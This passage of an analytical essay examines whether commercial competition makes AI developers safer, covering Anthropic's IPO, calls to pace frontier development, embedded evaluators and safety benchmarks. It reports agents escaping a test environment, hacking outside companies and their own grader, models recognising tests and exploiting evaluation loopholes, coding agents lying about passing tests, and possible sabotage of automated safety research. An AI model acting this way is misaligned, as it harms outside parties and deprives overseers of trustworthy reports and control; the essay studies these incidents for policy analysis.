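Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that would appeal to companies. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. An independent survey supports him on reliability. *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, from the technology research firm Futurum, reports on 820 business buyers in the first half of 2026. Some 55% named reliability and hallucinations (invented answers) as a top challenge in adopting AI, and 53% named privacy and security. The buyers judged success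 by productivity and cost. A supplier could meet all these demands without doing anything about biological weapons or loss of control.

The clearest sign of consumers rewarding a principle came in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. Many people evidently liked the refusal, although a week of headlines would have brought some downloads whatever the subject.

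It is less clear what else they were rewarding. At about the same time, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe, and downloads continued. The public could easily understand a refusal to help with surveillance, but few people would have read a revised safety framework, even though the revision had more to do with the disasters Anthropic was founded to prevent. The rise in downloads also did not stop a competitor from taking the work. Within hours of the Pentagon's response, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, while saying that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

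Downloads also matter less to Anthropic than to OpenAI, because about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to the investment firm InterCapital. InterCapital credits Anthropic's sales first to its models' strength at programming and second to its governance and safety research, which help it in regulated industries. An investment firm has reasons to make a company look attractive before a share sale, but the timing of Anthropic's growth supports this ranking. Anthropic had called itself a safety company since 2021, yet its annualized revenue was only about $87 million in January 2024. That figure rose to $1 billion by the end of 2024, $9 billion by the end of 2025 and $47 billion by late May 2026. A long-standing reputation for safety cannot by itself explain the sudden rise. Better models and the coding product Anthropic launched in February 2025 are a better explanation.

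The slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz attributed it mainly to product quality. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Fable's data retention rules put some customers off. Anthropic's general reputation for safety had not collapsed that summer, but it did not keep growth from slowing when rivals' products improved.

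Safety could still decide a sale between products of similar quality. *Two Anthropics* lists a drug maker, an airline and an insurer among Anthropic's customers, and says Anthropic won these contracts in direct comparisons with other suppliers. A hospital or bank may exclude any supplier its lawyers distrust before it compares performance. Safety would then help a company qualify for a contract that it wins on quality, and anyone looking only at revenue would attribute the sale entirely to quality. We could learn more by interviewing the people who chose the suppliers, including those who rejected Anthropic.

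Customers can also penalise safeguards. When OpenAI released Astra, it warned that the model's protections might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Fewer interventions don't have to mean less safety, since a better filter blocks fewer harmless requests while still catching dangerous ones. But Anthropic presumably advertised the reduction because it knew customers complained about interruptions.

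Large customers do have the means to demand more. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers pay by usage and have made no commitment for future years, so they could leave quickly. If a few of them insisted on outside evaluation before each release, every developer that wanted their business would have to consider it. But they could also leave for a cheaper or less restrictive model, and Futurum's survey suggests that this is closer to how they choose.

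### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares has good reason to advertise anything that investors will pay for. In the S-1 it filed in October 2026, Anthropic presented its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

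Outside shareholders therefore cannot use their votes to make Anthropic abandon its safety work or do more of it. They can still influence the company through its share price, which affects how cheaply it can raise money and how much its employees' holdings are worth. Axios wrote that some investors might discount the stock because the company must balance their interests against a public benefit. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to the brand, but its analyst advised investors to watch for safeguards that could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. Such investors value safety as protection against lawsuits and lost trust, but see it as a cost when it delays a sale.

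Anthropic lists its principles among the risks it faces. It warned of a political backlash, which could bring investigations and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff, according to Stanciuc. The company also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could seriously damage its reputation however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Consumers risked nothing by admiring the refusal behind that dispute, which had sent Anthropic's app to the top of the chart, but a business that sold to the government had to consider whether using Claude would cause it trouble.

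Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and noted that it did not plan to pace the frontier on its own. A month later, Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. If investors rewarded such sacrifices, one would expect Anthropic to have emphasized them more when it was asking for their money, though caution about lawsuits could also explain why it did not. The State of AI, an industry publication, had already noted that if Anthropic wrote about the danger as its own staff did, it would give hostile lawyers and short sellers an official admission that its main product might be catastrophic, but if it wrote less, its head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it.

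Early investors may have rewarded safety more generously. *Two Anthropics* argues that from 2021 to 2023 they paid a premium for a laboratory that would raise its rivals' safety standards, and that this premium should shrink now that Anthropic's focus on safety restricts which customers it can serve and how fast it can release some products. Investors have since valued the company at $965 billion, but that figure reflects both its safety reputation and its rapid growth, and outsiders can't separate the two.

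### Rare catastrophes

This evidence fits an economic objection to the race to the top. Customers notice a chatbot's mistakes every day and can switch to one that makes fewer, but they cannot see a catastrophe that a developer prevented. Most of the people harmed by such a catastrophe would not have been the developer's customers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about who could stop Anthropic's next training run, also argues that customers pay for safety they can see, but that they cannot slow a developer down.

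Limited liability makes the problem worse. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 billion a year and lowers the annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm each year, so society should want it. But the shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than $1 trillion, so the safeguard saves them at most $1 billion a year, less than it costs. In general, the owners gain Δp × min(L, V), where Δp is the reduction in the probability of disaster, L is the loss it would cause and V is the value of the company. Once L exceeds V, the owners have no financial reason to care how much larger it is. Insurance could in principle make a company pay for the rest through its premiums. But Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

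Securities law has the same limit. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic had told the public little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus addressed to them. A prospectus exists to inform people who might buy shares, so the omission is not a sign of bad faith. But an investor who reads every word may still learn little about the potential harm to other people.

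Defenders of the race to the top can reply that it was never supposed to depend on customers and shareholders alone. Amodei gave most weight to recruits, who understand rare dangers and often care about them for moral reasons. Outside evaluators and published grades can also reveal hidden practices, so that a bank with no expertise in biological weapons can still ask why its supplier scored badly. And some dangerous abilities threaten customers directly, so a company that fears AI-assisted hacking has its own reasons to want every developer to guard against it.

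This reply works well for practices that a developer can adopt without losing much and that a recruit can easily check, such as publishing a risk report or giving an evaluator access. Delaying a model is harder to reward, because the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead, and its employees own shares that may lose value. A candidate who joins because the company once delayed a model has to trust that it will do so again when far more money is involved.

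Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and had only themselves to blame for the race. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Amodei still regards the race to the top as a powerful counterweight to commercial pressure, but he now also wants legislation, which would bind developers whether or not their recruits and customers cared about safety.

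## The case that safety must slow the competition

People who hold the restraint view can welcome published methods, safety frameworks and outside tests and still think the main danger remains. A developer needs time to learn what a new model can do, whether it behaves well when unmonitored, and which safeguards hold, and faster progress leaves less time for this. If safety work never delays anything, it has to be done in whatever time the competition allows between one model and the next.

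Suppose a developer needs six months to understand a model well enough to control it. If it builds a new model once a year, it understands its newest model for half of each year. If it builds one every three months, it replaces each model before understanding it, however good its intentions, unless its safety staff can more than halve the time they need.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reproduced an argument by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond about why the time between releases may shrink. Human researchers work slowly enough that others can design better tests and strengthen their defences between releases. That time would nearly vanish if AI systems took over the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Hammond expected that advances which had taken three to six months would then arrive at least once a day. The forecast is speculative,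 but the argument holds even if the acceleration is far smaller. It fails if safety research speeds up as much as everything else, which is possible because AI systems help with both.

A delay also helps only if developers have something useful to do with the time. Amodei gave this as his reason for thinking that a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said he would use the time to develop better ways to inspect models' internal workings, give outside auditors practice, and investigate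 individual incidents in detail.

### Limits and sharing

A developer can limit itself, as OpenAI did when it paused model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual objection to doing this alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denied that frontier developers were in one. He argued that the situation had become dangerous enough for a lab to stop for its own sake, and that if one lab stopped, others could follow more easily. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he was much less confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks earlier.

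Developers could instead agree on a shared limit, so that none falls behind by slowing down, but they would need a measure to base it on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve, but warned that basing a limit on loss had drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks such as writing code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and keep making its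 model more capable.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting how companies use their computing power. Each company would log its workloads, classify them as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals. In their example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

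Laboratories could instead take safety out of the competition by sharing methods and incident reports. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test of its hacking skills. Irregular, the company running the test, had accidentally connected it to the internet, and the test's fictional target had the same name as the website. Irregular reported related incidents involving other laboratories' models in the same testing environment, so a prompt warning from one company could have helped several. OpenAI promised to bring laboratories and evaluators together to improve such testing. It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical assessments, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

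Sharing precautions lowers the safety tax, which is what a developer gives up to be safer, because no company has to discover them all itself. But sharing doesn't require anyone to slow down, so people who hold the restraint view would also want a limit.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

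Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that the tools were for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown in July, which helped people with different views of the danger to sign. The 1,386 signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented more bluntly that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive.

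Support for the letter was uneven across labs. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reproduced a first-day count that put signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The employee totals behind these percentages are rough figures from LinkedIn. He found xAI conspicuously missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter still played down the danger. He objected especially to its opening line about a dramatically better future, which he compared to engineers promising better commutes from a bridge that might collapse.

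The letter poses a problem for the race-to-the-top view, because senior people at the competing companies, including the view's best-known advocate, said in it that competition was stopping them from slowing down. But signing it required no sacrifice from their employers, since a company can support research into ways of slowing AI development while speeding up its own.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further in September, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI revealed on 21 July. OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

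The damage was small, but Amodei was alarmed that a large group of agents had cooperated against targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he thought every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

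His plan has three steps, and companies and governments need not take them in order.

**Embedded evaluators** would have employee-like access to a developer. They would check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose well before outsiders usually test a model. Only Anthropic is bound to take this step, and only by its own promise. Amodei asked governments to require the same of its rivals.

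Under coordination among democracies, frontier developers in those countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The agreement would bind them, but Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

For global coordination, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Only states could make these commitments. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China during negotiations.

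In his November essay, Amodei proposed turning much of this into law. His five requirements, which range from risk assessments to pacing itself, would bind other developers whether or not they agreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reported with approval that Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed and did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Amodei still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely.

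### What rivals said

OpenAI had already endorsed the employees' letter, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". After Amodei's essay, Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed with his assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the "direction is correct" but that the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

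Agreeing with an assessment doesn't commit a company to anything. Altman's response was the most specific, because he also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had already let METR examine their most capable internal models early in the year, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. xAI did not take part.

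### What access evaluators have

Anthropic moved first, announcing in September an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October it began giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment and workspace. SecureBio is also an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

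Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which partly answers Karpf's question about who would pay the evaluators. His doubt applies more to Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

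A developer can still keep much of the evidence behind an outside assessment from the public. In its first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, although they could publish their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, and a company guarding trade secrets would want the same redactions.

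OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms in the table come from participants in that programme, including Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), and from statements Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
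|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but within that run |
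| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz thought the programme plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but not Altman's promise.

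This is a mixed result for the race to the top. Altman responded to Anthropic's example almost at once with a matching promise, and OpenAI did bring in respected critics, but two months later the promise was narrower.

### Whether the plan binds enough

Critics who want a slowdown point out that the only step in force gives outsiders information without delaying anything. On the day METR published its assessment, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found the catastrophic risk from the company's July models low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz objected to the wider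 strategy, arguing that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices, and that the best practices it offers are "still woefully inadequate".

Defenders can reply that a shared limit is useless if nobody can check it, so evaluators have to be in place before the limit is. The public also learned about Anthropic's acceleration partly because the company gave METR access. Some supporters of pacing were not asking for AI to advance more slowly than it does now. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, had in mind a temporary limit that would still allow much faster progress than today's.

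Ball's version avoids the contradiction, but Amodei's is harder to defend because he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Anthropic never promised to do that alone. By the restraint view's own standard, Anthropic's commitment to evaluators will count when the company delays a model because an evaluator reported a problem.

### Whether it would freeze the leaders' position

The opposite complaint is that the plan would restrain companies too effectively, and would restrain the wrong ones. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company trying to catch up could read that as a promise to keep it behind. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that shortly before the employees' letter appeared, Anthropic had called for a crackdown on industrial-scale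 distillation, one of the cheapest ways for a trailing company to close the gap.

Whether a limit preserves the leader's advantage depends on what it restricts. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some scale of capability and a follower scores 80. If each may gain at most 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead while the rule lasts. If nobody may pass 110 until safety research reaches a milestone, the leader has to stop first and the follower can catch up. Pachocki's common limits are closer to this kind of ceiling. A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research would favour whoever owns the most chips, and the leader could use the rest to serve more customers. In Dean and Larsen's example of pacing, 51% of the company's computing power goes to customers.

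Regulators could also apply the limit only at the frontier, leaving smaller developers free until they reached it. That would answer the complaint made on behalf of start-ups, but it would not satisfy a Chinese developer, because Amodei openly wants the United States to stay ahead and thinks its lead helps make slowing down safe.

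## Whether the same work makes AI safer and more capable

If the work that makes a model safer also makes it more capable, a developer may not have to slow down to be safer. The company that led in one would then tend to lead in the other, and competition to build more capable models would also make them safer. If safety and capability work instead need the same researchers, chips and time, a company has to choose between them, and pressure from rivals may lead it to do too little safety work. Each description fits some kinds of safety work.

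### The safety tax and training on human feedback

The safety tax can be negative. The best-known example is InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that OpenAI described in 2022. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it might respond to a question by adding more questions. OpenAI's researchers retrained it on human feedback in three steps. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and uses the difference between two scores to predict which answer people will choose:

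P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. In the last step, the language model was trained to write answers that would score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from what it had learned by imitation.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often on tasks that required it to rely only on a given text. Retraining the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. This made the model both better behaved and easier to sell, for far less than a bigger model would have cost. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later in 2022, used nearly the same method.

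But the retrained models did worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step recovered most of the loss, so much of this tax came from a fixable flaw in the method.

But a model that does what people ask is unsafe when they ask for something harmful. When researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did. A safeguard against such requests has to make the model less useful to the person making them, and it usually has drawbacks for other users too. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, described in 2025, are separate models that check conversations for help with weapons. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased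 the computation needed to run the model by about 24% and blocked a few more harmless requests. Someone using Claude to draft a contract gains nothing from these classifiers. Better engineering can reduce the extra computation, but most customers would still not miss the classifiers if they were removed.

A more capable model can also need safeguards that a weaker one would not. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra protections in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

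### What safety benchmarks measure

If safety and capability sometimes improve together, a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, is named after this practice and examines how far safety benchmarks allow it. For each of dozens of models, the researchers combined results on tests of general knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, a weighted sum whose weights were chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

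Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with models' general capability and with the computing power used to train them. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests whether it can predict ordinary moral judgements. A model that knows more tends to do better on both, whether or not its developer has worked on safety. More capable models did not show the same improvement in resisting jailbreaks or avoiding sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They also looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

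Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should concentrate on goals that researchers can separate from general capability. This is sensible advice for deciding where to spend effort, since larger models will probably fix the other problems. But a benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still measure safety. A model that gives fewer false medical answers because it knows more medicine is safer for the patient, even though its developer deserves less credit for concern about safety.

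A correlation across models also can't show what would happen if a developer worked on one problem deliberately. The most capable models often come from the companies that do the most safety training, so either capability or training could explain a good safety score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in Anthropic's fellows programme, provides a more direct test. AI agents retrained models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Safety improved on these problems, with little gain or loss in general capability. A developer that neglects them therefore can't rely on general progress to solve them, or justify the neglect by claiming that solving them would ruin its product.

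The benchmarks have become less reliable since 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A more capable model might therefore get a better safety score partly because it recognises the test.

### Safety grades and capability scores

We can also compare whole companies. The table shows each developer's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its overall score, out of 4.3, in the Future of Life Institute's July safety index. The research group Epoch AI publishes the capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The units are arbitrary, but the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point lead equals roughly six months of progress. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the safety index on 3 June, so the table gives each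 developer's best capability score as of that date and as of 1 September.

| Developer | Safety score | Capability, 3 June | Capability, 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 157.7 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 161.7 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 154.6 | 157.1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 152.6 | 155.2 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 150.9 | 152.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 153.6 | 156.4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 152.1 | 156.2 |
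| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 149.2 | 155.2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 142.5 | 142.5 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the first three places on both measures, and Mistral comes last on both. If the two orderings were unrelated, the same three companies would take the top three places on both only one time in 84. The rank correlation between the orderings is 0.90 with the June scores and 0.75 with the September scores. These figures are at least evidence against the idea that a company must neglect safety to reach the frontier.

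The five developers in the middle provide almost no evidence. The correlation among them was 0.5 in June and −0.5 in September, because Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek released stronger models over the summer. By September, those three and Meta were within 1.3 points of each other, while Epoch's margin of error for each covered about four points. Nine companies are too few for a statistical result to remain reliable through changes like these, and the overall correlation depends heavily on the top three and Mistral.

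Capability scores have their own weaknesses. Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models may do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record index score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these two leading models met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

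Even a perfect correlation would not show that safety work had caused the capability, or the reverse. The three leaders have more money and more experienced researchers than most of the others, and could use them for both kinds of work. The safety index also rewards disclosure, which takes staff. The five developers that returned the institute's survey have the five highest safety scores. Their answers gave the graders extra evidence, and returning the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, although the graders also found no sign that it had a meaningful safety team. Some of the safety benchmarks behind the "current harms" grades may also partly measure capability, for the reason Ren and colleagues identified.

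Another problem is that the institute selected companies partly from a ranking of model capability, with allowances for region and for developers already in the index. A company that fell far behind because it put so much into safety would probably not appear, so the index can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

Changes over time are more informative, because they compare each company with itself. The institute had also graded eight of the nine developers in December 2025. By June all eight had more capable models, but only Meta's overall grade had risen. The grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen, and the other three had stayed the same. Meta's capability score had also risen most, by almost 20 points, which fits the idea that safety and capability improve together. But the other seven became more capable without getting better grades, so greater capability was not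 enough by itself to raise a grade. A lower grade doesn't prove that a company took less care, because the graders may have become stricter as models became more dangerous, and the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use.

### Accidents that customers notice

The type of accident may explain why safety and capability sometimes go together and sometimes don't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, separates product accidents, which harm the people who buy or use a product, from non-product accidents, which harm others. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files causes a product accident, while a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen causes a non-product accident.

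Under Trout's standard, a company should keep adding precautions until the next one would cost as much as the harm it prevents. Liability and the fear of losing customers push it towards that point for product accidents, though less so if buyers can't judge the risks. Preventing these accidents also counts as capability work, since an engineer who stops an assistant from accidentally deleting files has improved both safety and the product.

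Catastrophes that harm outsiders are different, partly because of limited liability and partly because safety research has high upfront costs and much of its benefit goes to competitors. Suppose a method costs $100 million to develop and would be worth $40 million to each of five developers. The total benefit would be $200 million, but a company that paid for the method alone and then published it would lose $60 million. If it kept the method secret, it would lose just as much, and the other four would be less safe. This is a problem for the race to the top, which relies on a leader giving its methods away. The leader has to earn the money back some other way, for instance by attracting researchers who admire it for publishing.

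Shared reputation creates a similar problem. Trout considers an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant that damaged public trust in the whole industry. If one developer's disaster would also harm its rivals' reputations, each developer benefits from the others' caution and bears only part of the damage from its own carelessness. Trout adds that young industries attract overconfident founders and that a race for market share can unbalance research spending.

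Trout's remedy is to require the large developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. This insurer could fund research that no member would pay for alone, and could charge careless members more. Trout accepts that insurance can make the insured less careful, and expects the arrangement to work only if the government designs the requirement well. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the study.

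The safety index fits this account. Seven of the nine developers received a better grade for current harms than for existential safety, which covers their preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. xAI and Mistral failed both. No developer scored above D+ for existential safety, and the panel called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". One of the graders, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that the race over capabilities had become more extreme and that companies had retreated from earlier promises. Weak market pressure may explain the lower grades, but controlling a system more intelligent than its makers may also be a harder problem than protecting users' privacy.

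Work on product safety would still help prevent catastrophes if the same faults caused both product failures and catastrophes. A coding agent that lies about passing a test annoys the customer today, and a much more capable one that lied about its aims could be extremely dangerous. A developer that learned how to train honesty into today's agent might be able to do the same with the more capable one. But customers reward developers for removing the lies they can detect. If training removes only those, the model may learn to lie where nobody checks, and the product will look better while the larger danger remains. Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens, but so far they have mostly measured faults that people already know how to find.

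### AI systems as safety researchers

Capability could also help safety more directly, because a capable model can do safety research. In the study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, the agents proposed training methods and data to improve results on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the researchers had held back, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents worked on.

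The researchers asked 28 experienced people to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people, who had at most eight hours and only one attempt. Still, a company that can run many such agents at once has a cheap way to reduce familiar failures, and it will get a better one whenever its models improve.

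This is the best evidence so far that a lead in development can become a lead in safety. It also gives some support to Anthropic's belief that a company worried about safety needs to be at the frontier. But a developer doesn't need the best model to reduce failures in small ones, and an outside group with access to a leading company's models could do the same work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the agents succeeded on failures for which researchers already had benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a more ambitious plan, in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe. The plan could fail because the first agents sabotage the research, or because neither they nor their human colleagues find a solution. In the second case, people would at least know that they had failed. The paper concentrates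 on another possibility, in which the research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Much of the work consists of "fuzzy tasks" that are hard to supervise, such as judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. The developer could then build the next model wrongly believing that it was safe, even if every agent had been trying to help.

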